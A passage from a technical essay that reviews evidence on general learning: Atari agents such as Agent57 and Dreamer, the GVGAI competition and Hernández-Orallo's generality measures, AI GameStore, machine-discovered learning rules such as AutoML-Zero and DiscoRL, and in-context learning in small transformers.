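In 2015, DQN (Deep Q-Network) became the first algorithm to reach human level on many of the games. It uses a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each joystick action from the screen. Its creators used the same network design and learning settings for every game, but they trained a new network from scratch for each one. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, also learns each game separately. It builds a model that predicts the consequences of actions and uses it to plan.

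Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that MuZero beat the human reference on 51 of the 57 games and that R2D2, another DeepMind agent, beat it on 52. Both scored more than 1,000% on some games but often learned nothing on the few where they fell short. An average can easily hide these failures, since an agent with 1,000% on 51 games and 0% on the other six would still average 895%.

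The difficult games had long delays between actions and rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it earns any reward, so random actions rarely earn one. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the penalty.

An agent called Never Give Up addressed the exploration problem by rewarding itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. This helped on hard exploration games but hurt performance on some other games. In Surround, for example, R2D2 got the best possible score, while Never Give Up did about as well as random play.

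Agent57 builds on Never Give Up and can adjust to each game. It learns 32 policies, each with its own weighting of novelty and its own discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. A factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 37% of its value, and a factor of 0.9999 does the same to a reward 10,000 steps away. Before each episode, a selector chooses one of the policies, favouring those that have recently earned high scores. With this selector and some changes that made training more stable, Agent57 became the first such agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games.

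Like a portfolio, the design has a fixed set of options and a rule for choosing among them, but the options are settings for learning, and none contains a way to play a particular game. The selector tries several settings and keeps the ones that work. It doesn't need to recognise a game such as Skiing to do this, so it could do the same on a new game.

Agent57's success on all 57 Atari games shows that one method can handle all of them, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work on a new game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues designed their changes around specific games that earlier agents had failed, so those games were no longer unseen tasks.

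Agent57 also needed a great deal of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored about 3,100 points in Alien after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion, which is about 48 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. MEME, the more efficient agent that the paper introduces, scored about 84,000 in Alien after 1 billion frames. Final scores in a game suite do not reflect how much practice an agent needed unless the rules limit practice.

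### Dreamer and the training recipe

Dreamer extends the approach well beyond Atari. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested it on more than 150 tasks from eight benchmarks, including simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). Dreamer has three neural networks. A world model predicts what will happen after each action, a critic estimates how good the outcome would be, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn mostly from futures that the world model generates.

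Using one configuration for all these tasks was hard, partly because rewards come in such different sizes. Dreamer therefore makes many of its predictions on a compressed scale:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

A value of 10 becomes 2.4, and a value of 10,000 becomes 9.2. Small values hardly change, and large ones no longer dominate training. Hafner and colleagues added several other techniques of this kind, then removed them one at a time on 14 tasks. Every technique helped on average, but each was critical on only some tasks and might make no difference on others. Dreamer's generality thus comes partly from combining partial fixes, although each fix responds to a property such as reward size, not to the identity of a task.

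Dreamer used nearly the same configuration on every benchmark. The learning rate, batch size and other such settings stayed fixed, while the amount of training per step of experience and the number of environment copies running at once varied between benchmarks. With this configuration, Dreamer matched or beat methods that experts had tuned for a particular benchmark.

The task count overstates the variety. Together, the benchmarks list 193 tasks, but the same 20 robot tasks appear twice, once with sensor readings and once with camera images. Another 26 entries are repeated Atari games with much less practice allowed. The number of distinct kinds of task, which mattered in the earlier storage calculation, is even smaller.

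Minecraft is the best evidence that the method works on a new task. Tuning for it would have taken too long, so Hafner and colleagues used the default settings. The agent started in a new random world each time and had to find or make 12 items in sequence, ending with a diamond. All ten agents they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, and none of the other algorithms they ran did. However, the researchers made the task easier by speeding up block breaking and turning crafting into single actions.

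Dreamer learns each task with separate networks. Hafner and colleagues aim to train a single world model across domains in future research. They contrast Dreamer with Gato, one network that learned many tasks by copying expert demonstrations but cannot improve on its own.

DQN, MuZero, Agent57 and Dreamer therefore each keep one training recipe across tasks but train new weights for every task. In Baxter's terms, the recipe is the learner and each trained network is a hypothesis about one game. Testing on many tasks selected for better recipes. People did most of the search for them, though later projects such as DiscoRL automated part of it.

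This supports a limited version of the selection claim. Requiring one configuration for every game acts as a crude complexity penalty on the training recipe because it rules out game-specific settings. Nothing comparable limits the trained networks. Dreamer's standard size is 200 million parameters, or 400 MB at two bytes each. An Atari cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kB, so the code for all 57 games would fit into roughly 228 kB. Because a network is so much larger than the game it plays, limited space does little to force it to reuse skills from other games.

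Whether Dreamer counts as one general program also depends on whether the measure includes its learned weights. It would be one program by Llopart's measure, but Schmidhuber's includes the weights, so by that measure Dreamer's Atari results come from 57 separate solutions with 11.4 billion parameters in total.

A high Atari score is much better evidence of general capability in the training method than in any one trained network. Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that such systems have to relearn from scratch when a game changes slightly, even though the technique behind them is general-purpose.

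### The General Video Game AI competition

In the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), entrants submit a program, called a controller, without knowing which games it will face, so it can't practise them beforehand. The organisers write the games in a special description language, which makes new ones easy to produce. The controller receives a structured description of the situation, so it doesn't have to interpret images, and a simulator in which it can try actions before choosing one. Many of the best controllers use the simulator for Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones.

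Hernández-Orallo used results from the 2015 competition to ask whether the best entrants were general players. The data cover 23 controllers and 49 games, each with five levels. Every controller attempted every level five times, for a total of 28,175 attempts. He treated each level as a separate task, making 245 tasks in all, and scored controllers by the share of attempts they won.

He then looked for a positive manifold, in which scores on different tasks correlate positively, so those who do well on some tasks tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in human mental tests more than a century ago. In one of his analyses, the average correlation between tests was 0.47 for people of normal ability and 0.78 for people of low ability.

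Among the game controllers, the average correlation between results on two tasks was 0.106, and 58% of the 29,890 pairs of tasks correlated positively. For a typical pair, results on one task account for about 1% of the variation in results on the other, so knowing that a controller had won one game would help little in predicting whether it would win another.

Random noise may explain some of the gap between these figures and Spearman's. Each controller's score on a task is based on five wins or losses, so luck affects it a good deal, and random variation lowers correlations. In some tasks every controller scored zero, and Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to those scores so that he could calculate a correlation. Those tasks should have correlations close to zero with the others.

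Controllers can also differ in overall ability even when the average correlation between tasks is low. He put all the tasks on a common scale with a variance of 1. If results on the 245 tasks had been unrelated, the controllers' average scores would have had a variance of about 1/245, or 0.004. The actual variance was 0.11, roughly 27 times as much. Some controllers were better overall, and the average over 245 tasks could detect this, though it predicted results on any single game poorly.

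Hernández-Orallo concludes that the best controllers were not really general-purpose players. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because it describes the whole group. An average correlation of about 0.1 could also arise if one controller were 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on every task and the other 22 showed no consistent differences. Ruling that out requires checking how evenly each controller performed.

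He also checked whether the correlation was stronger among better controllers, as it might be if progress in AI were making systems more general. The five best controllers had an average correlation of about 0.13 on the 53 hardest tasks. This is slightly higher than in the full group, but the difference means little with so few controllers.

### Why entrants turned to portfolios

Other researchers had already noticed that different algorithms did best on different GVGAI games, which makes a portfolio of algorithms attractive. If one method wins 90% of attempts on half the games and 10% on the other half, and a second method does the reverse, each wins 50% overall. A portfolio that always picked the better method for each game would win 90%, and one that picked correctly three times out of four would still win 70%.

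Testing on unseen games does not stop a designer from relying on a collection of specialists. The games all come from the same description language, so new ones may still belong to familiar kinds. A designer with a specialist for each kind then needs only a way to recognise which kind a new game is. The competition therefore tests generality across individual games more strictly than generality across kinds of game.

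Hernández-Orallo calls the extreme version of such a system a "big switch" and thinks that storing a solution for every task would be impractical if the range of tasks were very wide. The same argument about space supports the selection claim. But he sees no strict line between a portfolio and a general system. A controller that explores a new game to decide which method to use is already adapting to it, and how general it is depends on how far it can adapt.

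### Ability and generality

An agent can raise its average score on a suite without becoming more general. Hernández-Orallo points out that an agent can beat the best existing system on average by specialising in one subset of the tasks, with no improvement on the rest. A series of such gains would look like steady progress towards general ability, even if each came from a trick that worked for one group of tasks.

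He separates ability, or how well an agent does overall, from generality, or how evenly it does across tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, an informal report, compares two agents on five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| Agent B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.160 |

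A leaderboard would show a tie. Agent A seems more general, because its scores hardly vary, while agent B fails one task completely.

Variance alone can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. If task 3 were much harder than the others, agent B's record would be natural for a general system of limited ability, since it solves everything up to a certain level. If task 3 were the easiest, the zero would expose a strange gap. The 2018 report therefore defines generality with difficulty included. Let p(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent can do. Its capability C is the area under the curve of p(h), and its generality is

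1 / √(2m − C²), where m = ∫ h · p(h) dh

Two agents can have the same capability of 5 but differ in generality. If one solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, m is 12.5, the square root is zero and its generality is infinite, the highest possible value. If the other solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, m is 25, the square root is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

This definition is closer than a plain average to what people usually mean by a general system, but it needs a sound measure of difficulty, which suites often lack. In the GVGAI data, the correlation between a level's number and the controllers' average performance on it was −0.03, so higher-numbered levels were not noticeably harder.

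### A controlled test with cellular automata

The competition's results depended on which controllers people happened to enter. For his other experiment, Hernández-Orallo generated the agents at random and used every task of one type, the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a rule for updating a row of cells, which sets each cell to 0 or 1 based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. He joined 21 cells into a ring and placed an agent on one of them. The agent could see the two neighbouring cells, move, and change the cell it was on. Its reward increased with the number of 1s around it, and nearer cells counted for more.

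He ran 400 random programs of up to 20 instructions on all 256 rules. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, a little higher than among the human-made controllers, and 91% of task pairs correlated positively. This is surprising because nobody had designed or selected the programs to do anything.

This happened because all the tasks rewarded 1s, so a program that wrote 1s wherever it went did fairly well under many rules, while one that wrote 0s did badly. To test this, he reversed the reward for half the tasks, so that the agent had to surround itself with 0s in those tasks. He also let the agents observe whether their last reward had been high or low, so they could in principle work out which goal applied. With 256 new random programs, the average correlation fell to 0.004.

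The experiment matters for the measurement claim because a positive manifold can arise from a feature that all the tasks share by design, such as a common scoring rule, and a suite's maker could mistake the resulting correlation for evidence of general ability. But the experiment doesn't show that general ability is absent from such environments. The programs were short and random and had no loops, so few of them were likely to use the reward signal well. A competent learner could have done well under both goals, and a population of learners with different levels of skill might have produced a positive manifold again.

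### AI GameStore

Atari and GVGAI leave open which games a test of general ability should contain. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2026) propose sampling from the "Multiverse of Human Games", which is all the games that people could design and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and share them. They reject weighting by simplicity, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, because it would put most of the weight on games that nobody would want to play. They favor human games because, they argue, people use play to prepare for real life, so the games they make tend to exercise the skills they need.

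Nobody can sample from that space directly, so Ying and colleagues began with games people already play. They took the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries (7,500 chart places) and added 500 independent games from the Steam store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged whether each game could be played within a few minutes, produce a score, run in JavaScript and require little specialist knowledge. The final set had 100 games.

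Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description. Automated tests checked for bugs, and then the researchers played the game and asked for corrections, usually four or five times. They made ten games public and kept 90 private so that developers could not easily train on them.

The researchers tested seven models that accept both images and text: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. Unlike in the Atari research, each model played every game with the same weights and had to work out any unfamiliar mechanics during play. The game paused after each second of play so the model could process recent screenshots, update its notes and choose its next actions. For comparison, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes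 per game, without pauses.

GPT-5.2 had the highest score, at 8.3% of the human median, and Qwen3-VL-32B the lowest, at 4.7%. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. Models typically took at least 20 minutes to complete two minutes of play. All seven models date from 2025, so the figures do not cover newer systems.

The overall score combines two patterns. On 30 to 40% of the games, models got less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they made some progress, often reaching 10 to 30%, and they beat the median person on a handful of simple games. Ying and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which keeps a few huge scores from dominating but lets near-zero scores pull the average down sharply, so they raised every score below 1% to 1%.

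The choice of that floor has a large effect on the score. Suppose a model scores 0% on 35 games and 20% on the other 65. Its geometric mean is 7.0% with a floor of 1%, but 3.1% with a floor of 0.1%. An ordinary average of the same results is 13%. All three figures put the model far behind people.

Slow reactions do not seem to explain most of the gap, since the models did no better on games where timing hardly mattered. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or discovering hidden rules, and scores fell as a game required more of these abilities at once. In a puzzle about pouring coloured liquids between tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying a move the rules did not allow. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped.

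The 100 games are still a narrow sample of the space that Ying and colleagues have in mind. Every game uses only the keyboard and lasts two minutes, which excludes anything that takes hours to learn. Of the 70 games that depend mainly on one ability, 39 depend on coordination in space and time, and none on memory. The filters also weaken the guarantee that random sampling could offer, because Baxter's theorem would at best cover short, scorable, popular games, not human games in general.

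The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models had far longer to think, while the participants had a lifetime of experience with games and physical objects. The software around a model matters too. On the ten public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5% working through Claude Code, a program that helps it carry out long tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.9% in the standard set-up. Both the model and the software had changed, so the test cannot separate their effects. With only ten games, chance may also account for some of the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the lower score runs from 2.1% to 16.9%.

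## Machine search for learning algorithms: AutoML-Zero to DiscoRL

People designed DQN, Agent57 and Dreamer, so the success of those methods across many games is weak evidence of what an automatic search would produce. In a few projects, a program has searched for learning algorithms by proposing candidates, testing them on a set of tasks and keeping the ones that learn best. Researchers used this approach as early as 1994 to evolve a learning rule for a network of four neurons, but modern versions come much closer to testing the selection claim.

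### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete machine-learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Llopart later modelled his plan on it. Each program has three parts. Setup runs once and fills a small memory with starting values. Predict takes an example, such as a picture turned into a list of numbers, and produces an answer. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. Training alternates between Predict and Learn, while testing runs only Predict, on new examples. A program can therefore score well either by learning from the training examples or by having the solution in its code from the start.

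The programs use 65 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by high school. They left out derivatives, so the search had to construct any method that relies on them.

The search keeps a population of programs, typically 100 to 1,000. In each cycle it deletes the oldest program, picks ten at random, copies the best of the ten and usually makes one random change to the copy. The change can insert or delete an instruction, rewrite one of the three parts completely, or alter one detail of an instruction. A program's score is its median result over several tasks. The largest experiments used 10,000 processor cores, and each core could test thousands of programs a second because the tasks were tiny.

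One experiment varied the number of tasks, so it is almost a direct test of the argument from breadth. Each task was to imitate a "teacher", a small neural network with 72 random weights that turns eight numbers into one. With one teacher, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote the weights into the program. With as many as 100 teachers, it produced a program that starts from random weights and adjusts them by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. The published program has 14 instructions, and its rule for the second layer is only approximately correct.

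The selection claim predicts this result. The weights of 100 teachers total 7,200 numbers, but the programs had only 33 instructions and memory for 196 numbers, so they could not store 100 solutions. They also received no label for the teacher, so they would have had to identify it before using any stored weights.

But the experiment made the search much easier than usual. Real and colleagues allowed only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and they fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution. All 100 tasks were also of one kind. The program does learn, but the result does not show that many kinds of task would produce a broader learner.

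For a more open search, the researchers allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn and let program length vary up to a cap. The tasks came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task was to tell two classes apart after a random transformation had reduced every picture to between 8 and 256 numbers. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and 100 transformations of each pair make 4,500 tasks per collection, though the tasks vary little.

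In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. After the researchers retuned its constants, the best program classified 84.1% of full-size CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a linear method. It also scored higher on three other image datasets. It included several techniques that people already used, such as adding noise to the input and scaling every gradient to the same length.

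The evolved algorithms also came to reflect specific features of their training tasks, without storing any answers. When the researchers started from a working network and gave it only 80 training examples, evolution added a protective form of noise in 8 of 30 runs, but with 800 examples it never did. In some programs the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, equaled the length of a certain vector. That value happened to work well on the small tasks but might not on larger images, so the researchers had to find such lines and replace them by hand. A penalty on program length would not have removed these lines, because they are about as short as the constants that replaced them.

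### Evolved loss functions

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) applied a similar search to agents that learn from rewards. They searched only for the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. People designed the rest of the agent, including how it explores and how it stores its experience.

DQN's loss function compares two estimates of future reward:

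Y = r + γ · max Q_target(s′, a′)

δ = Q(s, a) − Y

Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s. The target Y adds the reward just received, r, to an older copy of the network's best estimate for the next state, s′. As in Agent57, γ is the discount factor. DQN minimises δ², which moves each estimate towards its target. This is called temporal-difference learning.

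The search represented each loss function as a graph of at most 20 operations and tried about 20,000 graphs in three days on 300 processors. Every candidate first had to train an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, and only those that passed went on to harder tasks.

The search started from random graphs and, with pole balancing as the only task, found DQN's loss without the discount factor. When the researchers added a spacecraft-landing task, it found the complete formula. Both searches reached the maximum score on their training tasks, so no one could have told from the scores alone that one rule was more widely useful.

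Searches that started from DQN led to two new formulas:

DQNReg = 0.1 · Q(s, a) + δ²

DQNClipped = max[Q(s, a), δ² + Y] + max[δ, γ · (max Q_target(s′, a′))²]

DQNClipped and DQNReg both counter DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards. If Y is 10, for example, DQN's loss is smallest when Q is 10, while DQNReg's is smallest when Q is 9.95. This shortfall carries over into earlier estimates, and with γ = 0.99 it can grow to 5 over a long game. DQNClipped behaves like DQN about 95% of the time, but it lowers estimates that are slightly too high, mainly early in training. Co-Reyes and Miao (2021) add in a blog post with the same title that the search consistently produced these two formulas when it started from DQN.

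After the pole-balancing test, the search for DQNReg used only three small grid-world tasks. Yet DQNReg beat DQN and two other hand-designed methods on all four Atari games reported in the paper. In Road Runner, it scored 65,516, against 44,127 for the best of the others. Four games are a small sample, and the scores for the older methods came from earlier papers.

The search found a general rule mainly because its language could express little else. Three small tasks could hardly have forced this result by using up the available space. A graph of 20 operations is too small to store a route through a maze, and its inputs have the same form in every game. The number 0.1 may still reflect the training tasks, because the shortfall it causes matters more in games with smaller rewards. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that this number might need tuning for each environment.

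### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, replaces the short formula with a neural network. Some of the same researchers had described an earlier version of the idea. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let the search decide both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. DiscoRL discovers a rule as follows:

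1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment. An agent is a network that chooses actions and makes predictions. The researchers leave the meaning of some predictions undefined.
2. One shared network, called the meta-network, receives each agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It produces targets for the agent's choices and predictions, and the agent adjusts its weights towards them. At first the meta-network is random, so its targets are useless.
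3. The system estimates how well the agents perform after these adjustments. It then calculates how a small change to each weight of the meta-network would have affected their performance. The result is called the meta-gradient.
4. The system changes the meta-network in the direction that improves performance, and the process repeats. New agents replace old ones after 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as experienced agents.
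5. At the end, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

Suppose a learning rule has one adjustable number, η, and changes an agent's only weight from w to w + ηg, where g depends on the agent's experience. If J(w) is the agent's performance with weight w, the meta-gradient is g · J′(w + ηg), the rate at which performance changes as η increases. DiscoRL does the equivalent calculation for every weight in the meta-network. This gives the search much more information than evolution, which uses only each candidate's score.

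The researchers produced two rules, named after the number of environments used to discover them:

| Tasks | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari (57 games) | Training | Training |
| ProcGen (16 games with randomly generated levels) | Unseen | Training |
| DMLab-30 (30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds) | Unseen | Training |
| Crafter, a survival game | Unseen | Unseen |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Unseen | Unseen |
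| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Unseen | Unseen |

On Atari, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, or about 14 times the human reference score, according to a reader's summary of the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). This was higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. An interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so an agent gets the same score whether it does rather badly or fails completely on its 14 worst games. The agents in the test started from scratch, but the search had already fitted their learning rule to the same Atari games.

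The unseen suites are a better test of generality. Oh and colleagues report that the rules performed well in games with radically different observations and actions, and when training much larger agents than those used for discovery. They describe the results across benchmarks as better than or competitive with the state of the art, so DiscoRL did not come first everywhere.

They also found that the rule improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. This supports the selection claim's emphasis on breadth, but comparing Disco57 with Disco103 can't show what kind of breadth matters, because the 46 added tasks were also harder and included a new kind of three-dimensional world.

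### Generated environments

Even 103 environments cover a small part of what a general learner might face, and people had to design all of them. The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed in 2019 that researchers automate the design of environments too. His research programme, AI-generating algorithms, combines searches for network architectures and learning algorithms with the automatic generation of training environments. Clune expects this to succeed partly because learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. DiscoRL automates much of the search for a learning algorithm but still depends on existing games.

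Two projects from 2026 generate the tasks as well. *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates algorithm-discovery tasks in fields that range from language modelling to predicting greenhouse gases. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) runs DiscoRL's procedure on a small scale with games made from random neural networks. In each game, one random network determines the state that follows each action. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the output of a second random network, and half on a third network's score for the resulting state.

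Gaspard kept only games in which a standard learner could beat simple action patterns, and used 16 of them to train a new learning rule. The trained rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 games in the study, including four generated games and six human-designed tasks that were not used to discover it. Training on random games can therefore improve how a rule learns in other games. But the trained rule did worse than DQN on all 16 training games and all six human-designed tasks.

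The table gives the average final scores on the human-designed tasks. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

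Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six tasks, even though DQN is much older and the games used to discover Disco103 included the usual versions of all four Atari games. Agents in this comparison had small networks, read the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for 4 million steps, while DiscoRL's own Atari tests used large image-processing networks and 200 million steps. Each average also comes from only five agents, and the difference in Seaquest is small compared with the variation between them. The results don't contradict DiscoRL's, but they suggest that the performance of a rule discovered on many games can still depend on the size of the agent and the length of training.

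GREMLIN's weakness is hard to interpret because Gaspard had only one discovery run and far less computing power. Disco57's best rule took about 34 billion steps to discover, roughly 150 times as many as GREMLIN's. More training might close the gap, or the random games might be too similar. Gaspard proposes comparing a fixed set of games with a constant supply of new ones, for the same number of steps. That experiment would test the coverage condition much more directly than comparing Disco57 with Disco103.

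### What took the place of a length penalty

None of the three main searches lowered a program's score for being long. AutoML-Zero set a maximum number of instructions and deleted instructions twice as often as it added them, to keep programs from growing unnecessarily. It also stopped any program that took more than four times as long as a plain neural network. Co-Reyes and colleagues limited the graph to 20 operations. DiscoRL trained its meta-network only to improve the agents' performance.

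Sharing one rule across environments can have some of the same effect as a penalty, because all the environments have to use the same weights. But sharing alone isn't enough, because a large shared network that could see the screen might learn to recognise each of the 57 Atari games and give the right moves for it.

DiscoRL makes it very difficult for its learning rule to store a solution to a particular game, such as Seaquest, by limiting the rule's inputs and what carries over between agents. The meta-network receives rewards, actions and the agents' predictions, but it doesn't receive the screen directly. When a new agent replaces an old one, everything the old agent learned about its game is lost, and only the shared rule remains. The rule could still treat games with frequent rewards differently from games with rare ones, much as Agent57 chose different settings for different games.

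These restrictions leave almost no room for DiscoRL to find anything but a learning rule, so it would have found one even if the researchers had used only one game. Using more games made the rule work in more environments. In AutoML-Zero's experiment with teachers, by contrast, a program could either store a solution or learn one, and it changed from storing to learning when the number of tasks grew. This makes AutoML-Zero's result the better evidence that breadth can force learning, although its tasks were far simpler.

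A cleaner test would run the same search with and without a length penalty. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the field severely lacks comparisons between methods.

The other conditions held to different degrees. DiscoRL had by far the best coverage, but all its tasks were games or game-like worlds with rewards, so they shared a lot of structure. AutoML-Zero had the most trouble with the search condition. Only about one in 10 million randomly generated programs could match a standard method on simple linear regression, even with the operations and program length chosen to help. Random search failed completely on the teacher tasks. Evolution succeeded because it could build on partial improvements. However, AutoML-Zero's language has no loops, so evolution would have to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

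### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that searches like these find algorithms that their designers have made easy to find. His main example is the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues. To run the best algorithm it found, a programmer would need to write perhaps thousands of lines of code based on human knowledge of reinforcement learning. The search supplies the loss function, which he estimates contains at most 104 bits of information. The researchers had deliberately chosen a language that could express existing algorithms, so he finds it unsurprising that the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning.

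Byrnes also gives a general reason to expect this pattern. Testing a learning algorithm is slow because the algorithm has to learn something before anyone can score it, so a search can gather only limited information about which designs work. He expects such searches to help choose settings within a design people already understand, but not to produce a complex learning algorithm that nobody understands.

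The objection is convincing for the evolved loss functions. Even a more generous count, which includes the choice of inputs to each of the 20 operations, gives only about 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes. The objection is weaker for AutoML-Zero, whose operations included no gradients or ready-made neural networks, but it does apply to the experiment with teachers, where the researchers supplied exactly the operations the answer needed.

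DiscoRL is a harder case for Byrnes. Its rule is a neural network whose weights all come from the search, and the meta-gradient carries information about each one. The researchers had to study the finished rule to learn what some of its predictions meant, and found that these predictions helped identify upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how uncertain the agent would be about its next action.

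These predictions can greatly affect performance. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares the Disco rule with a version that lacks auxiliary predictions, using Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. On a 16 by 16 grid, the version without them had a final normalised score 0.76 lower. On an 8 by 8 grid, the two versions finished level. When the rewards or the effects of the actions changed partway through on the small grid, the version without the predictions did better on average afterwards, so the predictions may sometimes slow adaptation.

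DiscoRL therefore counts against Byrnes's view that automated search can only tune a rule that people already understand. The other part of his objection largely stands, because people still chose the agents' architecture, the use of gradient descent and the kinds of information the rule could receive. The search discovered how to set the targets within that framework.

Critics have also replied that Byrnes defines learning algorithms too narrowly. Large language models learn in context using a procedure that nobody wrote. It came from ordinary training whose only objective was to predict text.

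## Counting the tasks: when small transformers switch from memorising to learning

A user might give a language model four product reviews, each marked "keep" or "discard" according to an unstated rule, and ask it to mark a fifth. If its answers improve as the user adds more marked reviews, the model is learning in context, which means it works out the rule from the prompt without any change to its weights. In Baxter's terms, the weights hold the learner, and the hypothesis exists only while the network processes the prompt.

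Like AutoML-Zero's programs, a network that trains only to predict the next item in a sequence can either store solutions to its training tasks or learn to work them out from examples. The selection claim again predicts a switch to learning as the number of tasks grows. It is hard to say how many tasks a large collection of text contains, so researchers have looked for the switch in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. At each position in a sequence, it can use everything that came before.)

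### Scrambled digits

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from the MNIST pictures of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose a random matrix and multiplied every picture's pixel values by it, which makes the pictures unrecognisable to a person. They also shuffled the labels, so that in one task every 3 might be labelled 8. The transformer received a sequence of pictures from one task, along with the correct labels of the earlier pictures, and had to predict each label in turn. It could get the first label right only if it already knew the task, but by the hundredth it had 99 labelled examples to learn from.

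For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier that received one picture at a time and so could not learn from examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, much as separate solutions took up more space with every task in the break-even calculation. But above a certain size and number of training tasks, the transformer could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks.

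To find out what the transformers had learned, Kirsch and colleagues compared their accuracy at the end of a sequence with their accuracy at the start. They did this for the training tasks, for new scramblings of MNIST, and for scramblings of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing. The results changed in three phases as the number of training tasks increased:

1. **Memorising.** The network does well on its training tasks from the first picture, and examples do not help.
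2. **Identifying known tasks.** Accuracy rises during the sequence, but only on the training tasks. The network uses the examples to work out which of those tasks it has.
3. **Learning new tasks.** Accuracy also rises on new tasks, including those made from pictures of clothing.

The transformers needed at least 8,192 training tasks to reach the third phase. Testing them only on training tasks could not have distinguished this phase from the second, because accuracy on those tasks improves with examples in both.

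The table shows accuracy after 99 examples. The transformer and the LSTM, an older type of network with a smaller working memory, had trained only on scrambled MNIST. The last column shows a network that learned each task from scratch by gradient descent. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Pictures | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
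| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The transformer did as well on clothing as one trained on Fashion-MNIST itself. It did poorly on photographs, but gradient descent did even worse, so part of the reason must be that 99 scrambled photographs are too few to learn much from. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45% when the researchers first processed the pictures with a network already trained on photographs. The gain came from that network's specialised knowledge of photographs, which the in-context learner could use but had not acquired itself.

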